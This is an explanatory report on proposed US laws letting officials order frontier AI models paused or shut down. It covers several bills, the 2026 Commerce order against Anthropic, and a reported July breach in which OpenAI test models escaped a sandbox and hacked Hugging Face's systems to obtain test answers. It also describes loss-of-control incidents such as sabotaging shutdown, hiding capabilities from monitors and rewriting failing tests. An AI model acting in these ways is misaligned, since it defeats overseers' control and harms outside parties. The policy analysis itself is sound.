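# Bills that would let government pause or shut down AI models in an emergency

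## What emergency authority over AI means, and what current law lacks

Emergency authority over AI is a statutory power that lets a public official act against an AI model or its developer immediately, before the usual rulemaking, hearing or trial. The official uses it by issuing an emergency order, a binding instruction to slow, restrict, suspend or shut down a model. Since 2024, American lawmakers, advocacy groups and at least one AI company have drafted bills that would create this power. The bills mainly concern frontier models, the most capable ones, and usually define them by the amount or cost of the computing used to train them.

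These proposals all address who could lawfully order a frontier model stopped if it suddenly became dangerous. The developer could stop it, and a judge might order it stopped if somebody had grounds to sue and there was time to hear the case. But Congress has given no federal official a power written for this purpose, and no American proposal to create one had become law by early December 2026. Congress has not agreed on a federal framework, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, which leaves AI to state laws and general-purpose statutes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, was still asking that month for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

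### What an order could act on

A developer trains a model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model's answers improve. After training, the weights are a very large set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Engineers call running a model "inference".

The effect of an emergency order depends on whether it applies to training, inference or the model's weights. A pause in training keeps a model from becoming more capable but leaves finished models running. An order to stop inference shuts down a working model, but the developer can restart it because the weights still exist. To prevent a restart, someone has to lock away the weights or take custody of them, which works only if nobody else has a copy.

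Whether a government can shut down an AI model depends on how the developer deployed it. Many frontier developers keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet, so an order to one company can cut off every user. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In that case, however well the law is drafted, an order can stop the developer's own service, but the downloaded copies will keep running on other people's machines.

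Developers also use models they have not released to customers, for research, coding or testing. Suspending customer access would not stop this internal use, and people outside the company may not know that the models exist. A statute that covers only products on the market would not apply to internal use.

### The Hugging Face breach

The best-known AI incident of 2026 happened during internal use. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their usual safeguards and meant to keep them off the internet. The models escaped and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, then into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to find answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company had never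 released and did not intend to. GPT-5.6 Sol, released the same month (Fortune, 2026), played a smaller part.

OpenAI had chances to stop the evaluation before the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents (models working through tasks on their own) on June 27, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July the security team opened an incident, rebuilt the affected service and let testing resume. The break-in followed within days. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on July 16; OpenAI connected it to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21. Two days later members of the House introduced two bills that would authorize emergency orders, the AI Kill Switch Act (2026) and the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI (2026) also found that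 its models had got into a few accounts on outside services during other evaluations.

OpenAI alone decided whether to continue or stop. After the break-in, it voluntarily deactivated the research model, quarantined its weights and delayed some training. A federal shutdown power would probably not have prevented the break-in, because officials cannot halt something they don't know about, and OpenAI's security leaders had not understood what the agents were doing. The power would have mattered after July 20 if an official had doubted that OpenAI had contained the model and wanted to order a shutdown.

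### A duty to keep an off switch, and a power to order its use

Bills in this area often combine two distinct measures: a duty on developers to maintain the technical ability to shut down their models, and a power for the government to order a shutdown. The sponsor's draft of the AI Kill Switch Act, dated July 13, 2026, puts them in separate subsections. Federal law provided neither when the bill appeared. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) notes that developers had no obligation to keep a working means of intervening.

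Legal authority to order a shutdown and the technical ability to carry it out are each of limited use without the other. If no official can order a company to use its off switch, the company decides, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. If the company never built a switch, an official's order may be impossible to carry out. A developer that cannot suspend a single feature or group of users may have to turn everything off to comply with even a narrow order, as happened to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in June 2026.

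### Why officials need a statute

American courts usually start from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) when they ask whether a president may act without clear permission from Congress. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court held that he lacked the authority. Justice Robert Jackson, in a concurring opinion that later courts adopted as their framework, sorted presidential action into three categories. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", and the outcome depends heavily on circumstances. His power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in this third category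 because Congress had already laid down other procedures. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) states the principle in a heading, "Authority Must Flow From Congress". An explicit emergency statute would move an AI shutdown order into the first category. Without one, government lawyers must argue that an older law already covers AI, and if a judge disagrees, the order falls into the second or third category.

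The Defense Production Act lets a president direct industry for national defense, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president block dealings with foreign parties in a declared emergency, and export law lets the Commerce Department require licenses for sensitive technology. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* counts all three among the more promising tools but concludes that robust oversight would almost certainly require new legislation. A Lawfare analysis addresses the narrower question of whether a president could make the vetting of models compulsory. It calls IEEPA a stretch and considers the Defense Production Act unlikely to provide a stable basis. Procurement law covers only the government's own supply chain, and Anthropic's models kept running for everyone else after the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk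 in early 2026.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models, for every foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies this as the first use of export controls to govern access to an AI model. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary government testing of models. The order expressly ruled out reading that framework as authority for mandatory licensing (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

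The two sides disagreed about the facts. The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that the government's letter gave no specifics of the security concern. Anthropic supported a statutory process for blocking unsafe deployments, but complained that the directive did not follow such a process.

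The legal basis was also shaky. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license, effective immediately. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly over chip sales to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter's text, which Bloomberg had published. One provision that Commerce cited deals with military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. A more basic problem is that a "deemed export" inside the United States requires the release of technology or source code to a foreign person. Customers who question Fable receive answers without seeing its weights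 or code, and Commerce's export-control bureau had classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

Commerce could have replied that foreign laboratories can train their own models on Claude's answers and so gain some of its ability without access to the weights. It could also have argued, as Rozenshtein suggests, that some answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. Neither argument fits an order against two entire models very well. The House had also passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

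On June 23 an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued. War on the Rocks reports that the suit invoked, among other arguments, the major questions doctrine, under which agencies need clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political weight. That doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down the administration's emergency-powers tariffs. Meanwhile, Commerce was bargaining with Anthropic, and it eased the restrictions on Mythos on June 26 and lifted the rest on June 30. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that Anthropic had promised to address security risks and to work with the government on protocols for future models. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to confine GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners,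 and that OpenAI complied without a formal order.

Both models that Commerce wanted off went offline the same day because Anthropic chose to comply first and argue later, and because the company could not check users' nationality. If it could have, both models would have stayed available to Americans, whether or not they were dangerous. An export rule also gives the government little power over an American company testing an unreleased model on its own machines, which is how the Hugging Face breach began.

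### The seven parts of an emergency clause

A statute written for the purpose has to settle seven matters, and the June letter is a useful comparison for each.

1. Who is covered. Bills usually apply to a "covered developer", a company above some threshold of computing, revenue or spending, and each bill draws the line differently. If the definition requires that the company offer its model to others, a laboratory that keeps its best model to itself falls outside. Commerce's letter named one company and two models.

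2. The trigger, meaning the event or finding that must come before an order. It may be harm that has already happened, which is easier to prove but comes late, or a finding of risk, which comes earlier and rests on somebody's judgment. Two terms recur. Loss of control means that a model acts against its developer's or operator's intentions in a way they cannot readily stop. Catastrophic risk means a risk of harm above a fixed size, for instance more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In June the trigger was a disputed jailbreak.

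3. The decision-maker: which official signs, and whom that official must consult first. Expertise matters here, and so does distance from politics. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court when the letter arrived, and Rozenshtein records the suspicion that the order belonged to a campaign to punish the company.

4. The permitted measures, from slowing a model down to taking custody of its weights. A clause may also oblige the official to choose a measure in proportion to the danger. Commerce had a license requirement to work with and not much else.

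5. Duration. A duration limit ends a single order after a set time unless the official renews it. A sunset clause ends the power itself unless the legislature renews that. The June controls lasted 18 days and stopped when Commerce decided to stop them.

6. Review. The developer needs to know where it can appeal, and whether the order stays in force meanwhile. Judicial review is a court's examination of whether the order was lawful; a stay suspends the order while that goes on. Arguments about due process and compensation arise at this point. In June the first legal challenge came from a customer, while Anthropic negotiated.

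7. Penalties for disobeying. These have to outweigh whatever the company would gain by keeping the model running, and the companies are very large: investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in the funding round before the June dispute.

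## The first drafts: model laws and licensing bills of 2024 and 2025

The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) was one of the earliest American drafts to fill in most of these parts. It is a model bill, which the Center, an advocacy group in Washington, wrote in the hope that a member of Congress would introduce it. It has no legal force unless Congress passes it. Most of the bill concerns permits for ordinary AI development, and the emergency powers are a backstop for cases in which the permits fail.

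### Gladstone AI's plan and the Center's bill

The Center tied its draft to an action plan by Gladstone AI, a safety company founded by brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris. The State Department commissioned the plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), but its title page carries a disclaimer that the contents do not reflect the government's views. According to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines to avoid catastrophic*, work on the plan began in October 2022 and involved conversations with more than 200 people, including lab executives and national security officials.

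Claims Journal (2024) summarizes the sequence of steps Gladstone proposed. The government would begin with interim safeguards, including export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI, and use the time gained to build basic oversight. It would then create a domestic legal regime under a new regulatory agency, followed by international rules. The Center for AI Policy's bill corresponds to the plan's "Line of Effort 4", which covers the domestic regime, although the Center did not endorse every suggestion in the 284-page document. Unlike Gladstone's plan, which called for safeguards before the new agency existed, the bill put the agency, the permits and the emergency powers into a single act, so none of them would exist until Congress had agreed to all of them.

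The agency would be the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The President would appoint its Administrator, subject to Senate confirmation. *RTFB*, by the commentator thezvi, reviews the bill section by section. The bill sorts models into four levels of concern. A model whose final training run used fewer than 10^24 computing operations initially counts as low-concern, and its developer has no duties. Above that threshold, developers must register their training plans and test the model every month. If it scores 80% on any of the listed benchmarks, they must stop training and report, so some pauses would be automatic and would not require an emergency. High-concern models require separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights and deployment.

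### What the emergency powers allowed

The Administrator, an appointee, could use the emergency powers before the President acted, but published accounts disagree on how long this could last. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, criticized the bill in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, writing that the Administrator could shut down the entire frontier industry for six months on his own authority. The Center's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024) that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. His organization drafted the clause, which is some reason to prefer his figure, but neither man quoted its text.

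The President could declare an emergency over a national security risk related to AI. The emergency could last up to a year, and only Congress could extend it beyond that. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, stop activities related to frontier AI, require safety precautions, limit access to hardware, seize model weights or impose a general moratorium. Another clause, as thezvi quotes it, allowed any other action within the statutory scheme that the Administrator "deems necessary to protect against an imminent major security risk".

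That power is very broad, because no harm has to have occurred and the catch-all clause depends on what one official believes is necessary. Anyone who ignored an emergency order and failed to take the steps within their power to comply would commit a felony, with a prison term of 10 to 25 years, according to thezvi.

The draft is more generous to developers in its permit process. A three-member panel decides each application within 60 days, and a refused applicant can go to an appeals board and then to court. But thezvi describes no separate appeal for emergency orders, so a developer would presumably have had to rely on the general law on suing federal agencies. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 revision did include compensation for innocent parties among its emergency provisions.

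### Seizing weights and hardware

A seizure power lets the government shut down a model itself instead of ordering the company to do it. Reason reports that under a presidential declaration, the Administrator could seize and destroy hardware and software. Guards could remove people from a facility or take "full possession and control of specified locations or equipment", and the Administrator could call on the FBI and federal marshals.

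The strongest case for seizure is that a developer might refuse an order, or might have lost control of its systems and be unable to carry the order out. Seizure also prevents a restart, and it would have had a firmer legal footing than Truman's seizure of the steel mills because Congress would have approved it in advance. The Constitution would still require just compensation if the government took private property for public use. That amount is hard to estimate for a model that was very expensive to train and that the government considers too dangerous to run.

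The drafters understood that agents can seize only the copies they can find. Under their clause on open-source models, regulators must weigh the risk that such a system "might be difficult or impossible to remove from the market". Control over published weights therefore depends almost entirely on the permit required before release.

### The objections and the replies

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the proposal an unconstitutional system of prior restraint, which means requiring people to get official permission before they publish. Chilson called it the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read in his career. He also grouped it with California's SB 1047, a milder state bill then before the legislature.

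Both sides overstated their case about the bill's breadth. Chilson wrote that the agency would govern everything from weather forecasting to weapons. Green-Lowe answered that the bill explicitly exempted benign systems such as weather models. In thezvi's reading, weather forecasting is on a list of uses that qualify for a fast-track form of less than two pages. Filing that form is a light burden, but it is not a full exemption.

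Green-Lowe gave a weaker answer to Chilson's complaint that open-source projects would have to verify and track all their users. Green-Lowe replied that these projects would pay no application fees and that regulators had to treat them fairly, which does not address tracking. thezvi, who broadly supported the bill, thought that a high-concern model with published weights would fail most of the criteria for a deployment permit, because its developer could neither trace its users nor stop them from modifying it.

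Several clauses supported the complaint about concentrated power. The Administrator could put an urgent rule into effect without the usual waiting period for congressional review. If Congress struck a rule down, the agency could change one material threshold or consequence by 20% and reissue it as a new rule. A court could overturn stricter definitions or scoring criteria only with clear and convincing evidence that overturning them was safe or that the Administrator had exceeded his authority. thezvi wanted the 20% clause deleted. Permit decisions could also depend on an applicant's reputation, and thezvi worried that a government might use this against a company it disliked. The suspicion in 2026 that the export order against Anthropic was a punishment makes that worry less hypothetical.

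One of the disputed clauses, headed "Major Questions Doctrine", looks more reasonable now. It declares that Congress intends to delegate broad authority over the security risks of advanced AI. A clear statement like this in the statute is the natural way to satisfy that doctrine, though Chilson saw the clause as an attempt to get around the courts. Commerce had no such statement to point to in June 2026.

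thezvi's main defense of the emergency powers is a question. If the President concludes that an AI system poses an imminent and dire threat, what should he do? Asking Congress for a new law would take too long, and acting without authority under some other name would be worse than a declared emergency. Chilson's article offers no answer for that case. Still, the argument supports a power to stop a particular dangerous project, and it takes a good deal more to justify a moratorium on a whole industry for up to a year.

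Jules Robins, a reader whose comments thezvi printed, worried about the opposite failure. Robins wrote that the bill depended on senior officials who embraced its purpose, and that its controls on specialized hardware might miss a model trained across many scattered machines. In his letter, Green-Lowe disputed how long the Administrator could halt the whole industry, but not the power to halt it or the seizure powers.

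The bill had no sponsor in Congress when Chilson wrote, and by the summer of 2024 its backers were asking for less. In June, Gladstone AI (2024) published a guide urging Congress to explore licensing, liability and whistleblower protections. In July, the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) cited the difficult legislative environment and focused on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblowers. The group returned to the full scheme in April 2025. Its *Model Legislation* (2025) presents a revised Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act that keeps the emergency powers but bases permits on independent private audits. Neither the original bill nor the revision became law.

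### The Romney bill: review before release

Senators seeking federal control over frontier models took a different approach, in which the government would make its decision before a model's release. On December 19, 2024, Mitt Romney introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (S. 5616) with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan. Its findings cite testimony that the government might lack the authority to respond to extreme risks from frontier models. The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, under a new Under Secretary with national security experience.

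The bill covers models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, are accessible to users in the United States, and are either general-purpose or built for fields such as biology and cyber operations. Before release, the developer runs an evaluation designed by the office and sends in the results. The evaluation compares the model with what a person could do toward a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without such a model. The office cannot require tests for anything else, so loss of control is outside its remit unless it takes the form of one of those threats.

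After receiving the developer's notice, the Under Secretary may open a review and has 90 days to finish it. If the risks to national security are still not sufficiently mitigated, the Under Secretary may prohibit deployment, and must explain why. The developer can then ask for a second review, which takes up to another 90 days, and can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who also has 90 days. Together, these steps could take about nine months. The bill creates no special appeal to a court. Knowingly deploying a prohibited model carries up to 10 years in prison, and breaches of the act bring fines of up to $1 million a day.

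Two gaps in the text would have caused trouble. The bill forbids the release of a model that the Under Secretary has prohibited, but it doesn't require the developer to wait during the review. The Secretary could perhaps have fixed that by regulation. The definition of a covered model is also circular if read literally, because a model awaiting release is not yet accessible to users. A court might well have followed the bill's obvious purpose instead, but a developer with good lawyers would have argued that its unreleased model wasn't covered.

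The bill gives the government very little power over a model already in use. A review begins when a developer gives notice that it wants to deploy, or when a developer that was refused asks for another review. If a company released its model during the review and the Under Secretary then prohibited it, the government could argue that the company had to withdraw it, because "deploy" includes providing access. But if the office allows a model and someone discovers a year later that it can help to make a pathogen, the bill contains no procedure for reopening the case and no power of recall. The Attorney General may ask a court to enforce the act, but the developer would not have broken it.

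The 118th Congress ended two weeks after Romney introduced the bill, and he retired from the Senate at the same time. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the bill as defunct in its entry *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024).

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill: testing as a condition of release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. The bill would have the Energy Department evaluate AI systems through an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Developers would have to hand over code, training data, model weights and other details if the Secretary of Energy asked, and those that deployed a system without first complying would be fined $1 million a day, as Reason (2025) reports.

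Hawley presented the bill mainly as a way to gather information, promising in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* that testing and oversight would leave Congress and the public better informed about the risks. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation called it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". He is partly right, because a department that decides whether a company has complied can hold up a release by asking for more. But the fine that Reason describes is for failing to comply with the program, not for a finding that a particular model is too dangerous.

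The same distinction limits what the bill could do about a model already on the market. A daily fine would put pressure on a developer that had skipped the program and gone on selling, but it would not apply to one that had complied, even if its model later became dangerous. The duty to hand over weights would give the department a copy to examine. This would not amount to seizure, because the company would keep its own copy and could go on running the model. The government would also have to protect its copy from theft.

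The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and had not become law by early December 2026. It will lapse when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress acts first. A longer draft from Senator Blackburn's office has a section with the same title as the Energy Department program, next to one on the "obligation to participate".

### Why clearance is not an emergency power

Under a clearance system, the developer has to go to the government, and delay mostly hurts the developer. Officials can take 90 days to review a model that nobody outside the company is using yet. An emergency order instead requires officials to act first, often on poor evidence and against a product that customers may depend on, and the harm may continue while they gather better evidence.

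The two large episodes of 2026 expose gaps in the Senate bills. Customers already had access to Fable 5 when the government learned of the jailbreak, so a review before release would have come too early to consider it. Romney's bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so OpenAI could have kept testing the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face breach without notifying anyone. The Center's draft would have applied to both companies because its emergency powers extended to any activity related to frontier AI, but officials would still have had to learn of the July tests in time.

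### What returned in 2026

The two House bills of July 2026 included a narrower emergency order than the Center's draft, which required no incident and allowed a moratorium on everyone. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, before issuing an order. The order goes to the company at issue, and the action it requires must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

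The FRONTIER Act is closer to the 2024 draft in letting officials act on a risk before the harm arrives. Representative Trahan's office explains in *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) that an emergency order requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a present or impending catastrophic risk. This wording is similar to the Center's "imminent major security risk". The act also creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, as Romney's bill would have done for AI safety. Its independent verification organizations resemble the private auditors in the Center's 2025 revision.

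Both House bills give the power to an existing department. In 2024, someone with political experience read the Center's draft at thezvi's request and objected most to its new agency, which would have had to hire staff and set up enforcement from nothing. The House bills' emergency orders also don't depend on the four permits, so an official could issue an order to a developer that had never applied for a permit. The general moratorium came back separately, in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which writes a pause into the statute itself. Under the Kill Switch Act's emergency clause, the Secretary orders the company to act and the company's own engineers have to carry out the order. The clause does not provide for forcible seizure.

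## The AI Kill Switch Act: shutdown orders from Homeland Security

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. Their bill, H.R. 9917, would add one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. It would require large AI companies to keep a working off switch and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The Secretary would act through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

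Lieu's office posted a draft dated July 13, ten days before the bill was introduced. The draft has the same long title as the U.S. Congress record of H.R. 9917, and the same dollar figures, deadlines and penalties as PolicyRisk's automated summary of the bill. One possibly important difference is that the summary describes a covered company as one that runs "or" offers a model, while the draft requires both. Broadband Breakfast describes the test much as the draft does, so the summary is probably just imprecise. But the draft's weak points depend on exact wording, so a small edit before introduction could have changed them.

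### Which companies and models the bill covers

A model is a "covered technology" if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices. The Secretary calculates this cost. Because the test uses market prices, a company with its own data centers can't avoid coverage by pointing to its lower costs. If cloud prices fall, a model will need more computing to reach the threshold.

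A company is a "covered entity" if it meets three conditions. It operates a covered model or a system that incorporates one. It offers the technology to third parties through a programmatic interface (which lets customers' software send requests), a hosted service or something similar. It and its affiliates together took in at least $500 million in gross revenue "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. The draft exempts anyone who offers a model only for personal, academic or noncommercial use.

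The words "such technology" are ambiguous. If they refer to one particular model, the bill would usually not cover the newest and most capable models, because a new model has no revenue from the previous year. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, could not have earned anything in 2025. A judge would probably prefer to count the revenue from all of a company's covered models. Even then, the bill would not cover a laboratory that spends billions on training before it sells anything. It probably would not cover a company that only publishes its models' weights either, because a download is not obviously similar to a hosted service.

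CISA could fix some of this. Within 90 days of enactment and every year after, the Secretary must update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology by rule. The Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, how developers make their weights available, and the need to reach companies whose work could advance cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities. Roll Call reported that CISA would also decide which security incidents count, but the draft's rulemaking clause doesn't mention incidents. Under that text, CISA could not change what Congress had written about them.

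### The off switch and the milder measures

A second CISA rule would require each covered company to be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut the model down. It would also have to be able to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk. The risk can be a covered incident, or just a violation of the law or the model's terms of service. The draft doesn't explain how shutting down a model differs from stopping inference, and none of the required abilities involves training.

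The account-level switch would make narrow orders possible, but only where somebody can identify the accounts, which Anthropic could not do in June 2026.

When writing the rule, the Secretary must also consider requiring milder measures, which the draft calls a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". A company might slow the rate at which a model answers, limit access to it, give it less computing power, disable one capability, suspend the model altogether, or move operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The Turkish news agency Anadolu lists several of these among the abilities that companies would have to maintain, but the draft only obliges the Secretary to consider requiring them. If CISA left them out, a company could comply by being able to suspend accounts and carry out a full shutdown, and the government would have few intermediate measures to order.

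The Secretary could also order a company to use a shutdown switch before the company has any duty to build one, because the emergency power has no waiting period and CISA has 90 days to write the binding rule. CISA's voluntary standards on how to shut a model down could come even later, up to 180 days after enactment.

### The four covered incidents

The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that one of four things has happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

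- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down a covered model, or interference with one;
- conduct by the model that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario.

Loss of control means that a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The draft's examples are a model disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, changing its operating rules or safety restrictions without authorization, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. The draft introduces these examples with the word "including," so other unintended goals count too.

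Only the second incident on the list requires any harm. *AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes loss of control as a risky action that the developer did not intend, but the draft's general definition doesn't mention risk. Read literally, the definition covers a coding assistant that rewrites a failing test instead of fixing the program. The proportionality requirement should keep the Secretary from shutting down a model over that. One advantage of the breadth is that officials could act before anyone was hurt if a model had started to evade its monitors.

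The list is narrow in other respects. It doesn't cover a developer's tests revealing that a model can help design a pathogen. It doesn't cover thieves stealing a model's weights either, because the relevant example concerns a model that gets hold of its own weights. The emergency clause does not let the government act on a credible risk alone. The phrase "credible risk" appears only in the rulemaking clause, as the condition for the graduated measures. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a broader claim in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, saying that the bill lets the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm.

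Lieu's office also presented the bill as an answer to the export controls on Anthropic's models. But those controls stemmed from a jailbreak in which people got around the safeguards and the model did what they asked. Anthropic attributes the jailbreak to Amazon researchers in Roll Call. The government could argue that helping them was a goal Anthropic never intended, but then every successful jailbreak would count as a loss of control. On the more natural reading, this jailbreak was not a loss of control, so Homeland Security could not have issued an order. Commerce might have used export law anyway.

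### One order from start to finish

Suppose a developer discovers on March 1 that its model has been deleting entries from the logs that staff use to monitor it. This is a covered incident, which the developer has 15 days to report, so the department might not hear about it until March 16. The Secretary can subpoena documents and open an investigation sooner, but only if someone in the department already suspects a problem.

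The Secretary then consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom has a veto. If the Secretary determines that an incident has occurred, the Secretary can issue the order without a hearing. The order must be proportionate and "may include" any of the actions for which companies must keep a switch. That wording arguably allows other measures, such as a pause in training, though a company could fairly reply that Congress meant only measures like those it listed.

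As soon as practicable, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of its operation), tell operators and users how the order affects them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The company keeps the weights throughout. The department must then verify compliance by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. The Secretary must also report to Congress on the determination, the actions ordered and the company, but the draft sets no deadline.

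The company has 48 hours, until March 19, to petition the Secretary for reconsideration. The petition does not suspend the order. The Secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal, so the company would have its answer by March 24. The company also has until May 16, 60 days after the order, to ask the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit to review it. The draft sets no deadline for the court's decision and has no provision on whether the court may suspend the order in the meantime.

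The draft sets no time limit on an order and does not require the Secretary to review it later. A company that fixed the fault after the 48 hours had passed would have no formal procedure for asking to switch its model back on. The Secretary's power to issue these orders also has no sunset clause.

A company that defies the order faces a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, the maximum penalty is almost 15 times what it earns from the technology in a day. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its models would take in more each day than the maximum penalty. The department must also give a company notice and the opportunity for a hearing before fining it. In an urgent case, the better remedy is probably a federal court order, which the Attorney General can seek even before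 a violation.

Another clause could weaken these provisions. A company does not violate the act if a "technical defect" causes the breach and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a faulty report, but the clause also applies to emergency orders, so a developer whose off switch failed because of a software fault could have 30 days to repair it without penalty.

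### Would the bill have reached the July breach?

Lieu's office cited the Hugging Face breach as a reason for the bill and claimed that the bill addresses it, but the draft may not cover the research model mainly responsible. OpenAI had never released that model, and Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. OpenAI itself would almost certainly have been a covered entity, unless a court applied the revenue test model by model.

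The draft supports a wider reading. Only computing cost determines whether a model is a covered technology, because the third-party test is part of the definition of the company. Once OpenAI qualified through its commercial models, an unreleased model could also be covered if it cost enough to develop. OpenAI would argue that the words "such technology" limit its duties to the models it sells. Under either reading, the bill would not cover a laboratory with no commercial product.

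The testing exemption is a bigger obstacle to applying the law, because OpenAI told the models to attempt advanced cyberattacks as part of an evaluation, which looks a lot like red-teaming. Anadolu concluded that the breach was more a warning about what such systems could do than an event that would necessarily have triggered the law.

However, the draft defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment". CFO Dive quotes OpenAI's statement that the models escaped a "sandboxed testing environment" (one sealed off from other systems). Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that the models exceeded the evaluation's intended scope when they took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. These facts support the argument that the exemption stopped applying once the models escaped. OpenAI could still rely on the words "or other structured testing", which the draft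 doesn't define.

The government would also have to show that one of the four incidents had occurred. Loss of control is the most likely candidate, since the known facts concern a break-in and test answers, with no deaths and no reported damage near $100 million. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". If the goal was to do well on the test, OpenAI intended the goal and objected only to the method. The government could reply that nobody at OpenAI intended an attack on another company, and that leaving a sandbox without permission is close to the draft's example of a model that alters its safety restrictions.

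The government's arguments are probably stronger, but the dispute is close enough that a cautious Secretary might not sign an order. Another could sign anyway, because the order would bind OpenAI during a legal challenge. By then there would have been little left to shut down, since Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own systems and OpenAI had deactivated the research model. An order could still have forced OpenAI to preserve the evidence, and inspectors could have checked that the model was off. Congress could remove much of the doubt by specifying that a test ends, under the act, when a model leaves the environment its developer set up.

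### The supporters' case

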